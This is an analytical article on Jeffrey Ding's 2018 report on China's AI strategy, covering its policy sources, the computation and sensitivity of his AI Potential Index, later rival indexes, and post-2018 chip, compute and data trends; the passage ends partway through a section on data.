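# Jeffrey Ding's "Deciphering China's AI Dream" (2018) and its AI Potential Index

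## The 2018 report and what it drew from Chinese policy documents

*Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018, is Jeffrey Ding's report on China's strategy to lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). Ding wrote it as a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humankind. He read Chinese policy documents, often in his own translation, to find out what officials wanted and how they hoped to get it. He also combined statistics into the AI Potential Index, on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33.

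Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa at age three and reads Mandarin. In the podcast interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, he told Wiblin and Harris (2020) that about 60 percent of his reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin. He also started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translations. By the time of a later interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, he was teaching political science at George Washington University.

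The report appeared at a time of excitement about AI in China. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Two professors who advised on China's AI plan later called this a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. Tsinghua University's *人工智能驱动的中国经济数字化转型* (2018) examined four years of queries on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and found that AlphaGo's win set off a rapid rise in public awareness of AI, while interest in the underlying techniques grew quickly only a year later.

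In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "State Council plan"), which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In Washington, people began to talk of an arms race. A National Security Council memo about mobile phone networks mentioned China winning the "algorithm battles". A month before Ding's report, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) complained in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* of "numerous unfounded reports" that China had overtaken the United States.

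Ding divided his report into four parts, each built around a belief he considered a myth. In "Context", he compares the State Council plan with earlier Chinese plans and with other countries' strategies, and disputes the belief that China's AI planning began with that plan. In "Components", he examines the policies themselves and disputes the belief that they all form a single top-down design. In "Capabilities", he measures China against the United States and rejects the claim that China is winning the AI arms race. In "Consequences", he discusses safety, war, the economy and social control, and disputes the idea that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety.

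In 2018, Ding mostly disputed who was ahead in the AI arms race. In the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019), he rejected the term "arms race" itself. He argued that Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, but nobody can count AI that way, and that the real competition is over who adopts it best throughout an economy.

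What ties the middle of the report together is a list of four "drivers", the inputs on which AI development depends:

- **Hardware** means the chips that train AI algorithms and run them afterwards.
- **Data** means the examples from which those algorithms learn.
- **Research and algorithms** covers the methods and the people able to invent or improve them.
- **The commercial AI sector** is the companies that turn the technology into products, along with the money behind them.

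Ding used the list twice, first to sort China's policies and then to sort his statistics. He knew that the drivers affected one another (better chips make new algorithms practical, for instance) and that experts disagreed about which mattered most.

Ding translated a plan, looked for its precursors among earlier Chinese plans, and compared it with what other governments were doing. For the foreign comparison, he relied on a 2017 book by researchers at the technology company Tencent and a government think tank. The book described America as defending its lead, Japan as the "robot superpower", and China as moving from "running after" to "setting the pace". Chinese writers thought China was catching up to three AI reports that the Obama White House had issued, while many Western observers believed that China had been first with a national AI strategy and that the West now had to catch up.

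Ding went further and suggested that American policy partly shaped the Chinese plan, but his evidence for this is weaker. Some analysts saw similarities between the texts, and Baidu searches for AI jumped around the time of the first White House report. But search volume does not show what the drafters read, and the biggest jump of 2016 followed AlphaGo. Ding acknowledged in a footnote that he might be "mirror-imaging", or assuming that another government reacts to events as one's own would.

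### The targets in the State Council plan

In the plan, translated in *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy into English, the State Council claims that China ranks second in the world for scientific papers and patents. It also admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and is short of top talent. One stated principle is that the market should dominate, with companies choosing the technical direction and government providing planning, support and regulation. The plan sets out three stages.

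| By | Aim | Core AI industry | AI-related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | Over RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | Over RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | Over RMB 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | Over RMB 10 trillion |

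Ding measured the growth required in the first stage against estimates from iiMedia, a Chinese market research firm. iiMedia put the output of China's AI industry at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and expected about RMB 15 billion in 2017. The first-stage target of RMB 150 billion was ten times the 2017 figure, so the report describes tenfold growth in three years.

That would mean more than doubling every year. The later targets require much slower growth, about 22 percent a year to go from 150 billion to 400 billion in five years and about 20 percent a year to go from there to 1 trillion. The growth rate for the first step depends on iiMedia's number, and Ding acknowledged in a footnote that the State Council might have started from a different estimate.

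*Beijing's AI Strategy*, Laskai's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the industry at around RMB 10 billion when the plan came out, which would make the target a fifteenfold increase. The trade newspaper DigiTimes reported an estimate, credited to China's industry ministry, of RMB 360 billion for 2017. That is 24 times Ding's baseline and more than double China's 2020 target for core AI. The estimates presumably covered different things.

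Ding conceded that the boundary of "core AI" was fuzzy and took what he thought was the most credible definition from an older document, the "Internet Plus" AI plan of May 2016 (available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). The plan listed nine areas of technology. One was core AI, meaning general-purpose work such as deep learning research, chips, sensors and computer vision. The others were applications such as smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. Some companies fit both categories. Baidu, for example, does basic research in deep learning and also builds self-driving cars. The State Council's drafters may also have used a different definition a year later. The 2016 plan aimed for an AI market worth "hundreds of billions" of RMB by 2018, which makes little sense beside the State Council's core AI target of 150 billion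 for 2020 unless the two documents measure different industries.

The unit is a smaller problem. Ding argued that the targets refer to "gross output", which adds an industry's sales to final customers to its sales to other industries. DigiChina's translators used the vaguer word "scale". Gross output counts some things more than once. For example, a chip is counted when its maker sells it to a camera company, and again as part of the camera's price. This makes gross output larger than the industry's contribution to GDP, so the two are not comparable.

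Foreign forecasts were no more reliable. Ding found predictions in a McKinsey report that put the world AI market in 2025 at anywhere from $644 million to $126 billion, a nearly two-hundredfold range. He noted that China's 2025 target was towards the high end, if the forecasts referred to core AI. Chinese officials wanted the core industry to be between six and seven times as large in 2030 as in 2020. That ratio is reliable, and much more so than "tenfold in three years", because it compares the targets with each other and needs no outside baseline.

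### An old strategy with many authors

Ding's case against the first myth is strong. The State Council had put AI sixth among 69 major tasks in a 2016 plan for emerging industries. In February 2017, AI became a national "megaproject", a status that brings substantial funding. Much of the AI strategy follows the template of a fifteen-year science plan that the State Council issued in 2006, which included sixteen megaprojects, an estimated RMB 500 billion in research funding and an explicit goal of "indigenous innovation", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

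Ding's other precedent is biotechnology. The government began with a modest programme in the 1980s, then created a coordinating body and thirty key laboratories, and spent about RMB 1.5 billion on the field between 1986 and 2000 through its main science programme. Ding saw some success in cloning and in research on viral epidemics, but China accounted for only 2.5 percent of the new molecules discovered between 2007 and 2015, against 56.3 percent for the United States. Triolo and Goodrich pointed to national pushes for the "internet of things" in 2008 and "big data" in 2013 that seemed to have petered out.

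In Ding's view, AI differed from biotechnology because of the companies involved. BGI, China's genomics giant, raised $81 million in its initial public offering, about one three-hundredth of what the e-commerce company Alibaba had raised in its own. Most of Alibaba's business has nothing to do with AI, but Ding pointed out that in October 2017 the company announced $15 billion for research and development, with AI among its priorities. At the exchange rate Ding used, that is more than sixty times what the state's programme had given biotechnology in fifteen years.

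This supports the argument against the second myth, that the strategy is monolithic. Triolo and Goodrich described the government as "riding a wave" of private development already under way, and Ding later borrowed the phrase. Goodrich had commented on Ding's draft, so their agreement is not entirely independent. But the plan's translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, took a similar view in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* in August 2017. They wrote that private companies had the data and could pay for the talent, so government scientists and planners were unlikely to lead. Later that year the science ministry recruited companies that were already flourishing, naming Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek as a "national team".

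The ministries were also divided. In the 2016 "Internet Plus" plan, four agencies shared the job of advancing AI: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. A year later, the State Council plan created an implementation office under the science ministry, and Ding found no mention of the other three. Laskai thought the science ministry was trying to regain control of high technology. The planning commission set up an industry alliance of over 200 companies that autumn, and in December the industry ministry issued its own action plan, which appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation*. By then, fifteen agencies had joined the science ministry's office.

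Ding saw in this the beginnings of the kind of infighting that had marred the 2006 plan, when prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in *Nature*. He may have been right, but his evidence for AI was an omission from a document and an office that included fifteen agencies, not a public quarrel like the one over the 2006 plan. Involving fifteen agencies might also be an ordinary division of labour for a technology that affects health, policing and the army.

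Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council plan, which supports Ding's claim that the central government was following local governments. However, the Shanghai and Wuhan policies that Triolo and Goodrich listed both date from November 2017, after the plan, and they found that local plans mostly echoed national themes. The influence therefore seems to have run in both directions. MacroPolo (2018) argued that the plan more or less had to work this way, because AI has too many uses for central planning and the state must rely on companies, while local officials encourage activity of every kind.

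### From policy to the four drivers

The government tried to catch up in chips largely by spending money. A 2014 policy favoured "national champions" such as Tsinghua Unigroup, and the fund it launched had raised more than $20 billion. Officials also encouraged companies to buy foreign chip technology, but such purchases were becoming harder. In September 2017 the White House stopped a state-backed Chinese fund from buying an American chip company, only the fourth time a president had blocked a takeover on national security grounds. The science ministry also started a project to build an AI chip by 2021 with twenty times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40. Ding described China's supercomputers too, but left them out of his index because he thought their link to AI was too speculative.

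China's data policy worked mainly by keeping data in the country. The 2017 cybersecurity law stopped foreign firms from storing Chinese customers' data abroad, and censorship of Facebook and Google had already left the home market to Chinese platforms. Ding called this data protectionism and noted that it also kept companies from pooling data across borders. He also doubted the common view that Chinese firms could use personal information however they liked. In January 2018 the government released a privacy standard that one specialist judged more onerous than the European Union's data protection law.

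The State Council plan has two methods for increasing the number of AI researchers, "gathering" and "training". Gathering meant paying researchers to come to China. The long-term version of the Thousand Talents programme offered RMB 3 million in grants and an allowance of RMB 1 million, and it selected 1,510 scientists from 6,200 applicants between 2009 and 2011. Studies found that the very best mostly stayed abroad, put off by a research culture focused on instant results and by worries about their children's schooling. Training, which was much slower, meant AI degrees and institutes at Chinese universities. The two methods could work against each other. Ding said in 2019 that the recruitment schemes favoured people with foreign experience over equally good researchers who had stayed in China, which gave young researchers a reason to leave.

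In the commercial sector, the main instrument was the government guidance fund, an investment fund that a local government or state-owned company sets up to steer capital into favoured industries. These funds had put more than $1 billion into Chinese startups. Ding reported that they were on course to outgrow private venture capital, citing RMB 3.3 trillion against 2.2 trillion for 2016. But this compares a fundraising target with money that private funds had raised, and neither figure is specific to AI. Elsewhere he was more sceptical, noting that none of the 911 guidance funds had yet managed a successful exit (selling a stake at a profit). The state also sought influence over technology companies, more than 35 of which had set up Communist Party committees, and regulators were discussing 1 percent stakes that would bring seats on company boards.

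The last part of the report is brief and more tentative. On safety, Ding found that a chapter in the Tencent book called for "strong regulations" on AI, while some Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. He also found that three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions. He thought Chinese military writing on AI was mostly abstract and focused heavily on American projects, and that drones were the most likely early use. He considered economic gain China's main motive, citing a forecast that AI could add 26 percent to the country's GDP, but he worried about a cycle of boom and bust. On social control, the State Council wrote of AI's "irreplaceable" role in keeping society stable, and the police were testing new surveillance techniques in Xinjiang. Ding expected AI to strengthen the planned "social credit" system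 for rating citizens, though by 2020 he was stressing that the actual system was low-tech and consisted of blacklists and credit scores.

### Policy texts as evidence

Some of the people who knew the State Council's 2017 plan best criticized it. Rogier Creemers, one of its translators, compared it to a Santa's list and thought that certain phrases were there only to placate rival departments. Laskai found few concrete steps. Both still took it seriously, because leaders spend political capital on such a plan and lower officials read it to learn their superiors' priorities. Its wording is decent evidence of those priorities and of which ministry has prevailed. Such a plan also prompts further documents. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan recalled that the 2017 plan had set off a chain of them, and he still ranked it as more important than the State Council's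 "AI+" policy of August 2025.

These policy documents are evidence of what the Chinese government wanted, not of what it achieved. A ministry's call for a chip twenty times better than Nvidia's, for example, shows that it wanted such a chip and perhaps that it lacked one. Ding made this point himself in 2020, when he criticised the assumption that a government with an AI plan has solved the problem. He added that central planning for uncertain technologies often fails and can do harm.

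Ding's method had another weakness. He argued that companies and local governments were doing much of the work, but the documents that are easiest to find and translate come from the central government, so relying on them draws attention to national planning. Within eighteen months, Ding told the Future of Life Institute that he had probably overemphasised government policy, and that if he rewrote the report he would look more closely at localities and at firms like iFlytek. In the 2018 report, he checked official ambitions against the statistics in the third part, where he tried to count what China actually had.

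## The AI Potential Index: how it was computed and how firm its result was

Ding designed the AI Potential Index to estimate each country's share of the world's AI capabilities. A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of the technology. Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so he built a composite index from eight proxy measures. He sorted them under the four drivers and expressed each as a percentage of the world total.

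| Driver | Proxy measure | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chipmakers, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| Commercial AI sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
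| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds one of the field's leading conferences.

Ding first averaged the proxies within each driver. For hardware, this gave China (4 + 7.6) / 2 = 5.8 and the United States (50 + 42.4) / 2 = 46.2. He then averaged the four driver scores, in the order of the table:

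China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

He rounded these to 17 and 33, which leaves about half of the world's AI capabilities to everyone else. The biggest difference is in hardware, where the United States leads by 40.4 points, more than its leads in research and the commercial sector combined.

Ding weighted the drivers equally in this first version. Because some drivers have more proxies than others, the individual proxies have unequal weights. Mobile phones make up a quarter of the index, while each hardware or research proxy makes up an eighth and each commercial proxy a twelfth.

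### How much data would have to count

Data is the only driver on which China leads, so it is the only one that could close the gap if given more weight. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, called data the "primary means of production" and believed China's lead in it would outweigh its weaknesses elsewhere. Ding used the index to work out how much weight data would need for Lu to be right.

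Suppose data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers. China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and the American ones to 124.6, so the two countries draw level when

48.5 + 20*w* = 124.6 + 5.5*w*

which gives *w* = 76.1 / 14.5, or about 5.2. This is the break-even weight. Data would then carry about 64 percent of all the weight in the index. Both countries would score between 18 and 19, so China would barely improve on its 17, and nearly all of the change would come from the fall in the American score.

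Ding wrote that data would have to be "over four times" as important as each other driver, which is correct but understates the figure. In a footnote, he multiplied the data scores by a factor *x*, divided all the other scores by *x*, and found that the totals matched when *x* was about 2.29. The importance of data relative to another driver is therefore *x* divided by 1/*x*, which is *x* squared, or about 5.2. Ding seems to have noticed that he was multiplying and dividing by more than 2, and multiplied 2 by 2 to get four.

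The more serious problem is that the break-even weight depends heavily on the data scores. It equals 76.1 divided by China's 14.5-point lead in data, which is based entirely on shares of mobile users. Ding had an estimate from the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that China would hold 20 percent of the world's data by 2020, but he couldn't find a comparable figure for the United States, so he used mobile users for both. China's share of mobile users matches that estimate. The American share of 5.5 percent is the weaker number because it has no such support and because American companies collect data from users all over the world. If the true American share of data were 10 percent, data would have to count 7.6 times as much as each other driver to break even. If it were 20 percent, no weight would be enough.

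Ding's measure of data could also understate China's lead. He cited a report that Chinese consumers make 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. If a better measure gave China a lead of 50 points, data would only need to count one and a half times as much as the other drivers. Lu's claim is also easier to defend if Chinese companies can buy the chips they need abroad. Removing hardware from the index, while keeping Ding's measure of data, lowers the break-even weight to about 2.5.

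Ding had doubts about whether data deserves such a weight. He credited Helen Toner, who commented on his draft, with the point that future algorithms may need less ready-made data, for instance when robots train in simulations. In 2019 he told Wiblin and Harris that people often overstate the data advantage. He thought they confused an authoritarian government's ability to control its population with an ability to make its economy more productive.

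### Changing the inputs

Ding tested only the weight of data, but his report contains enough numbers to test the other weights. The scores below are recalculated from the figures he printed and are not his own results. The last column divides China's score by the US score.

| Change to the index | China | US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Drop data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
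| Drop hardware | 20.9 | 28.0 | 0.75 |
| Drop research | 17.2 | 30.9 | 0.56 |
| Drop the commercial sector | 14.2 | 29.7 | 0.48 |
| Drop startup funding for 2017 | 14.4 | 32.9 | 0.44 |
| Use Tencent's investment estimate | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| Add supercomputers to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |
| Weight all eight proxies equally | 17.9 | 37.0 | 0.48 |
| Multiply the drivers instead of adding them | 15.0 | 25.0 | 0.60 |

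China stays behind in every row, so Ding's main claim, that China was not winning, did not depend on any single statistic or driver. The "about half" figure is much less secure, because the ratio ranges from 0.39 to 0.75 depending on which driver one leaves out. China comes nearly level only if one removes both hardware and research. It then scores 22.9 to the United States' 23.3, and using Tencent's investment estimate would put China ahead.

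Startup funding is an especially poor guide to a country's lasting capabilities because it can change so much in a year. China's share of the world total rose from 11.3 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, a jump that adds about three points to its overall score of 17. There is still a case for keeping the newer figure, since several of Ding's other numbers were already two years old and the Chinese industry was growing fast.

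Ding took his figures for investment between 2012 and 2016 from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research organisation, which put the total at $2.6 billion for China and $17.2 billion for the United States. He also cited an estimate by Tencent's research institute and the data company IT Juzi of $9.6 billion for China and $14.8 billion for the United States. This second estimate gives China 33 percent of the world total, five times the share he used. He noted that the period covered by Tencent's figures was unclear, which is a fair reason to avoid them, but he relied on the same Tencent report for three of his other proxies (AI companies, AI experts and FPGA financing).

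Including supercomputers, which Ding left out, would have helped China more. In June 2017, China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest machines and the United States had 168.

The last row of the table concerns the formula. Adding up the driver scores lets a country make up for bad chips with plenty of data. Ding thought that the drivers affected one another, and if each is of little use without the others, it makes more sense to multiply the four scores and take the fourth root. A low score on one driver then lowers the result more than it would in a sum. Both countries' scores fall, but the American one falls more, because its 5.5 for data is the lowest driver score either country has.

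### Problems with the proxies

All of these tests reshuffle numbers that Ding had already chosen, so they cannot reveal whether the numbers measure the right things.

Hardware affects the result more than any other driver, and its two proxies are poor. The first, semiconductor production, covers chips of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The second, the financing of FPGA makers, covers a minor type of chip, and only two of each country's top ten chipmakers made it. The two Chinese companies had raised $34.4 million between them, compared with the state's $20 billion chip fund. The index leaves out graphics processors, although Ding wrote that they were the best option for training AI and that four of the top ten American chipmakers specialised in them, while none of the top ten Chinese ones did.

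Better data might have made China look worse, though. According to the Tencent report, total financing for China's semiconductor industry was 4.3 percent of the American figure. Dropping the FPGA makers and relying on semiconductor production alone lowers China's overall score slightly, to half of the American score.

Ding's count of mobile "users" is a count of subscriptions, which is why the United States has 416.7 million, far more than its population. His percentages also imply different world totals. China's 1.4 billion at 20 percent implies 7 billion subscriptions worldwide, while the US figure at 5.5 percent implies about 7.6 billion. Using the larger total for both countries would cut China's share to 18.5 percent but leave its overall score at 17. The choice of measure matters more, because almost everyone in both countries has a phone and the data driver therefore comes close to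 measuring population.

The research measures are better, but they have gaps. Tencent counted people who worked at AI companies as "experts", so its count is partly a second measure of the commercial sector. The count also gives beginners and veterans equal weight, although nearly half of the American researchers had more than ten years' experience and only a quarter of the Chinese ones did. The conference figures stop in 2015. China's share of AAAI presentations had risen from 12 percent in 2010 to over 20 percent by then, so the old data probably made China look weaker than it was.

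Ding wrote that China's AI industry was around a quarter of the size of America's, but his scores for the commercial sector driver are 25.9 for China and 41.1 for the United States, which puts China at 63 percent of the American level. The driver's three proxies give very different ratios. China had 55 percent as many AI companies as the United States, 15 percent as much investment between 2012 and 2016, and 26 percent more startup funding in 2017. If Ding had scored the driver to match his text, China's overall score would have been about 13.

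Ding called the index a "first-cut" estimate, said that the proxies were "not perfect by any means", and explained that he could only use measures with reliable figures for both countries. He also listed things that he could not quantify, such as the quality of data and the presence of exceptional researchers. These caveats allow for errors of a point or two in the scores. But he also said that the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the specific numbers, and those relative sizes change when the inputs change. The index therefore supports the claim that China was behind the United States far better than the claim that China had half as much AI potential. It also doesn't measure how widely businesses used AI, which Ding later regarded as the real competition.

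### Ding's second attempt

Ding wanted the index to give a rough idea of what a country could do if it put all its resources into building advanced AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that his colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI had debated whether to release it. By October 2019, in a talk they published with the interview, he was calling it "not a good approximation". For example, he now thought the number of mobile users had no meaningful effect on who would lead in self-driving cars.

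He had tried to do better that June, in written testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. As he explained to the Future of Life Institute, he replaced the single score with three separate comparisons:

- **Inputs and outputs** covers what a country puts into AI research and what comes out, such as spending and publications.
- **Layers of the value chain** separates the basic software on which others build from the algorithms that companies license and the products they sell.
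- **Subfields** compares countries in computer vision, language processing and other branches of AI one at a time.

China led the United States on some measures, although it scored 17 on the index and the United States scored 33. Inventors in China filed 900 facial recognition patents in 2017, against fewer than 150 in the United States. Ding thought Chinese firms might also have an advantage in processing the Chinese language, since they had the most reason to work on it. But he thought Google's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise were far ahead in self-driving cars, and he cited a finding that American companies had developed 66 percent of open-source deep learning frameworks. American military patents that mentioned "autonomous" or "unmanned" outnumbered Chinese ones by more than seven to one between 2003 and 2015. He concluded that China was not poised to overtake the United States, which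 was consistent with the index.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Ding reused some statistics from the index. Patents are also a doubtful measure of ability, and the number of facial recognition patents may reflect demand for surveillance. Still, the new method was an improvement, because readers can see which evidence supports each claim.

In the October talk, Ding called the underlying mistake the "technology abstraction problem". People talk about "AI" as though it were one thing that a country has more or less of. He had complained to the Future of Life Institute about an article that called China the world leader in a particular type of image-generating algorithm, because it was unclear whether that meant the best researchers, the most papers or the most military uses. He had built his index to make such talk more systematic, but it combined all of these things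 in one number. For data, he now recommended a framework by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, which has five dimensions instead of one.

### Other indexes

Other researchers kept building composite indexes, usually with many more statistics than Ding used. The news company Tortoise Media started its Global AI Index in 2019, and by 2024 it had 122 indicators for 83 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), who compared it with their own index in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, objected that some of its indicators, such as total public spending on research and development, were not specific to AI.

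Their own tool, from Stanford University, combines 42 indicators in eight groups. Four senior members of the team each set weights for the indicators and groups, and the tool uses the median weights, though visitors to the website can choose their own. For 2023 it gave the United States 70.06 and China 40.17. Even with 42 indicators, the scores still depend on judgement. The team thought education was important but gave it a low weight because the data were patchy. The education group counts only AI degree programmes taught in English, which is an odd way to measure education in China.

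Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, put the two countries much closer together, at 68.1 for the United States and 59.4 for China. They used seven dimensions and weighted research and industry most heavily. The United States led on six and China on "social impact", which includes the use of mobile payments and industrial robots.

It is tempting to line these scores up and conclude that China had risen from about half of the American level in 2018 to 87 percent in 2025. But the indexes use different scales. Ding's scores are shares of a world total, so zero means none at all, and a country with 20 percent of the world's AI companies has twice as many as a country with 10 percent. On Stanford's scale, the top country on each indicator gets 100 and the bottom one gets 0:

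score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

If three countries have 50, 40 and 30 AI patents, they score 100, 50 and 0. The second country then appears to have half as many patents as the first, when it has four fifths as many. If a fourth country with no patents joins the index, the second country's score rises to 80, although neither its patents nor the leader's have changed. One score can't be read as a multiple of another because the zero is arbitrary, just as a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C.

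Li and Yin avoid this dependence on the other countries by setting fixed upper and lower limits, or "anchors", for each indicator. But the ratio then depends on the anchors, which they do not list. They report that private AI investment in the United States was nearly 12 times China's in 2024, yet they score the United States 14.8 and China 11.2 for industry and the economy. Those scores also include other indicators, but readers could not infer the twelvefold difference in investment from them.

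Even two editions of the same index can be hard to compare. *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, from Outlook Business, gives China's 2024 score in the Stanford tool as 36.95, against 78.60 for the United States. It also says that Britain ranked sixth in 2023, but Fattorini and colleagues had ranked it third for that year, so Stanford appears to have revised the data or the method in between. China's apparent decline from 40.17 may therefore not reflect any change in China.

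Indexes also disagree about more than China and the United States. *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compares seven leading rankings of countries' AI readiness and governance and finds average correlations of only 33 to 47 percent. It attributes this to confused definitions, missing data and time lags, among other things, and warns that governments may "invest for the index" instead of building real capability. Part of the disagreement arises because some indexes measure capacity and others measure governance, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides the field this way, with capacity covering things like research, skills and infrastructure, and governance covering ethics and democratic values.

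These low correlations are between rankings of many countries, and the rankings can still agree on the top two. Ding, Stanford, and Li and Yin all put the United States ahead of China. They chose different statistics, scales and weights, so the order they agree on is better supported than the size of the gap in any one of their scores.

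## What later measurements show about chips, data, research and companies

Later figures can show whether Ding chose useful drivers for his index and whether the expectations he stated alongside the statistics came true. They cannot show that his scores of 17 and 33 were wrong, because he based the index on figures for 2012 to 2017 and did not project those figures forward.

### Hardware

Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for chips when Ding wrote his report, and he thought catching up in AI hardware "may take a long time, if it happens at all". So far he has been right. *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026) puts the American share of world chip sales at 53.4 percent in 2025, slightly above the 50 percent Ding recorded for 2015.

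That figure still covers chips of every kind. Researchers can now estimate compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, which is much closer to what Ding wanted to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, measures compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million such chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

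Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside a processor and feeds it data. Huawei has relied partly on foreign parts, and a teardown of its best chip of 2025 found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. It also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts the Chinese lag at five to ten years.

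China has more AI compute than it makes. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful here because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but that many are weaker models.

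Other ways of counting give different shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute, and including it would raise the share to roughly 8 percent.

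American export controls explain part of the shortage. Ding had mentioned an earlier ban on selling Intel's high-powered Xeon chips to China, but the controls that began in October 2022 went much further and covered the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In 2025 it had 55 percent and Chinese chipmakers had 41, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported that Nvidia's share fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, when Huawei alone had 28.

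This market share is weak evidence that Chinese chips were catching up in quality, because the US and Chinese governments were both keeping Nvidia out of China. Washington lifted its ban on one Nvidia chip, the H20, in July 2025 and agreed to sales of the stronger H200 in December, but by then Beijing was steering companies towards Chinese suppliers.

Whether the controls are worth keeping is a separate dispute. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that they should stay because Huawei can't catch Nvidia. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, reports that engineers at Shanghai's annual AI conference put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. Graylin agrees that the controls hurt Chinese laboratories, but thinks the laboratories have now organised themselves around the shortage, so tightening the controls further would achieve less. He and McGuire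 disagree more about what Chinese companies would do with better access to Nvidia's chips than about how far behind Huawei is. The companies might buy Nvidia's chips and neglect Huawei's, or use the extra compute to overtake American laboratories.

Ding singled out Cambricon, a state-backed startup then worth $1 billion, whose chips were reportedly six times faster than standard graphics processors at deep learning. Cambricon shipped about 116,000 AI cards in China in 2025, or 3 percent of the market. Huawei, whose chips Ding had praised only for use in phones, shipped 812,000. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were likely to dominate Chinese AI servers, so Cambricon may yet do better.

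In 2017, China's science ministry announced a project to beat Nvidia's M40 chip twentyfold by 2021. It is unclear whether the project produced such a chip, but going by the manufacturers' specifications, the target was not very demanding. The M40 performs about 7 trillion calculations a second, so the target was about 140 trillion. Nvidia's V100 already performed about 125 trillion that year, and Huawei's Ascend 910 reached 256 trillion in 2019 using only about a quarter more power than the M40. (The newer chips use less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for most AI.) China had a chip that met the target two years early, but it was still behind because Nvidia had also kept improving its chips.

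### Data

Mobile subscriptions have lost more relevance than any of Ding's other proxies. A language model learns mostly from text and computer code, much of which anyone can collect from the public internet. A Chinese company can train its models on English websites, and another million phone contracts in Henan add almost nothing to the data it can collect. Phone records of payments and journeys are useful for recommending products or detecting fraud, but not for teaching a model to write software.

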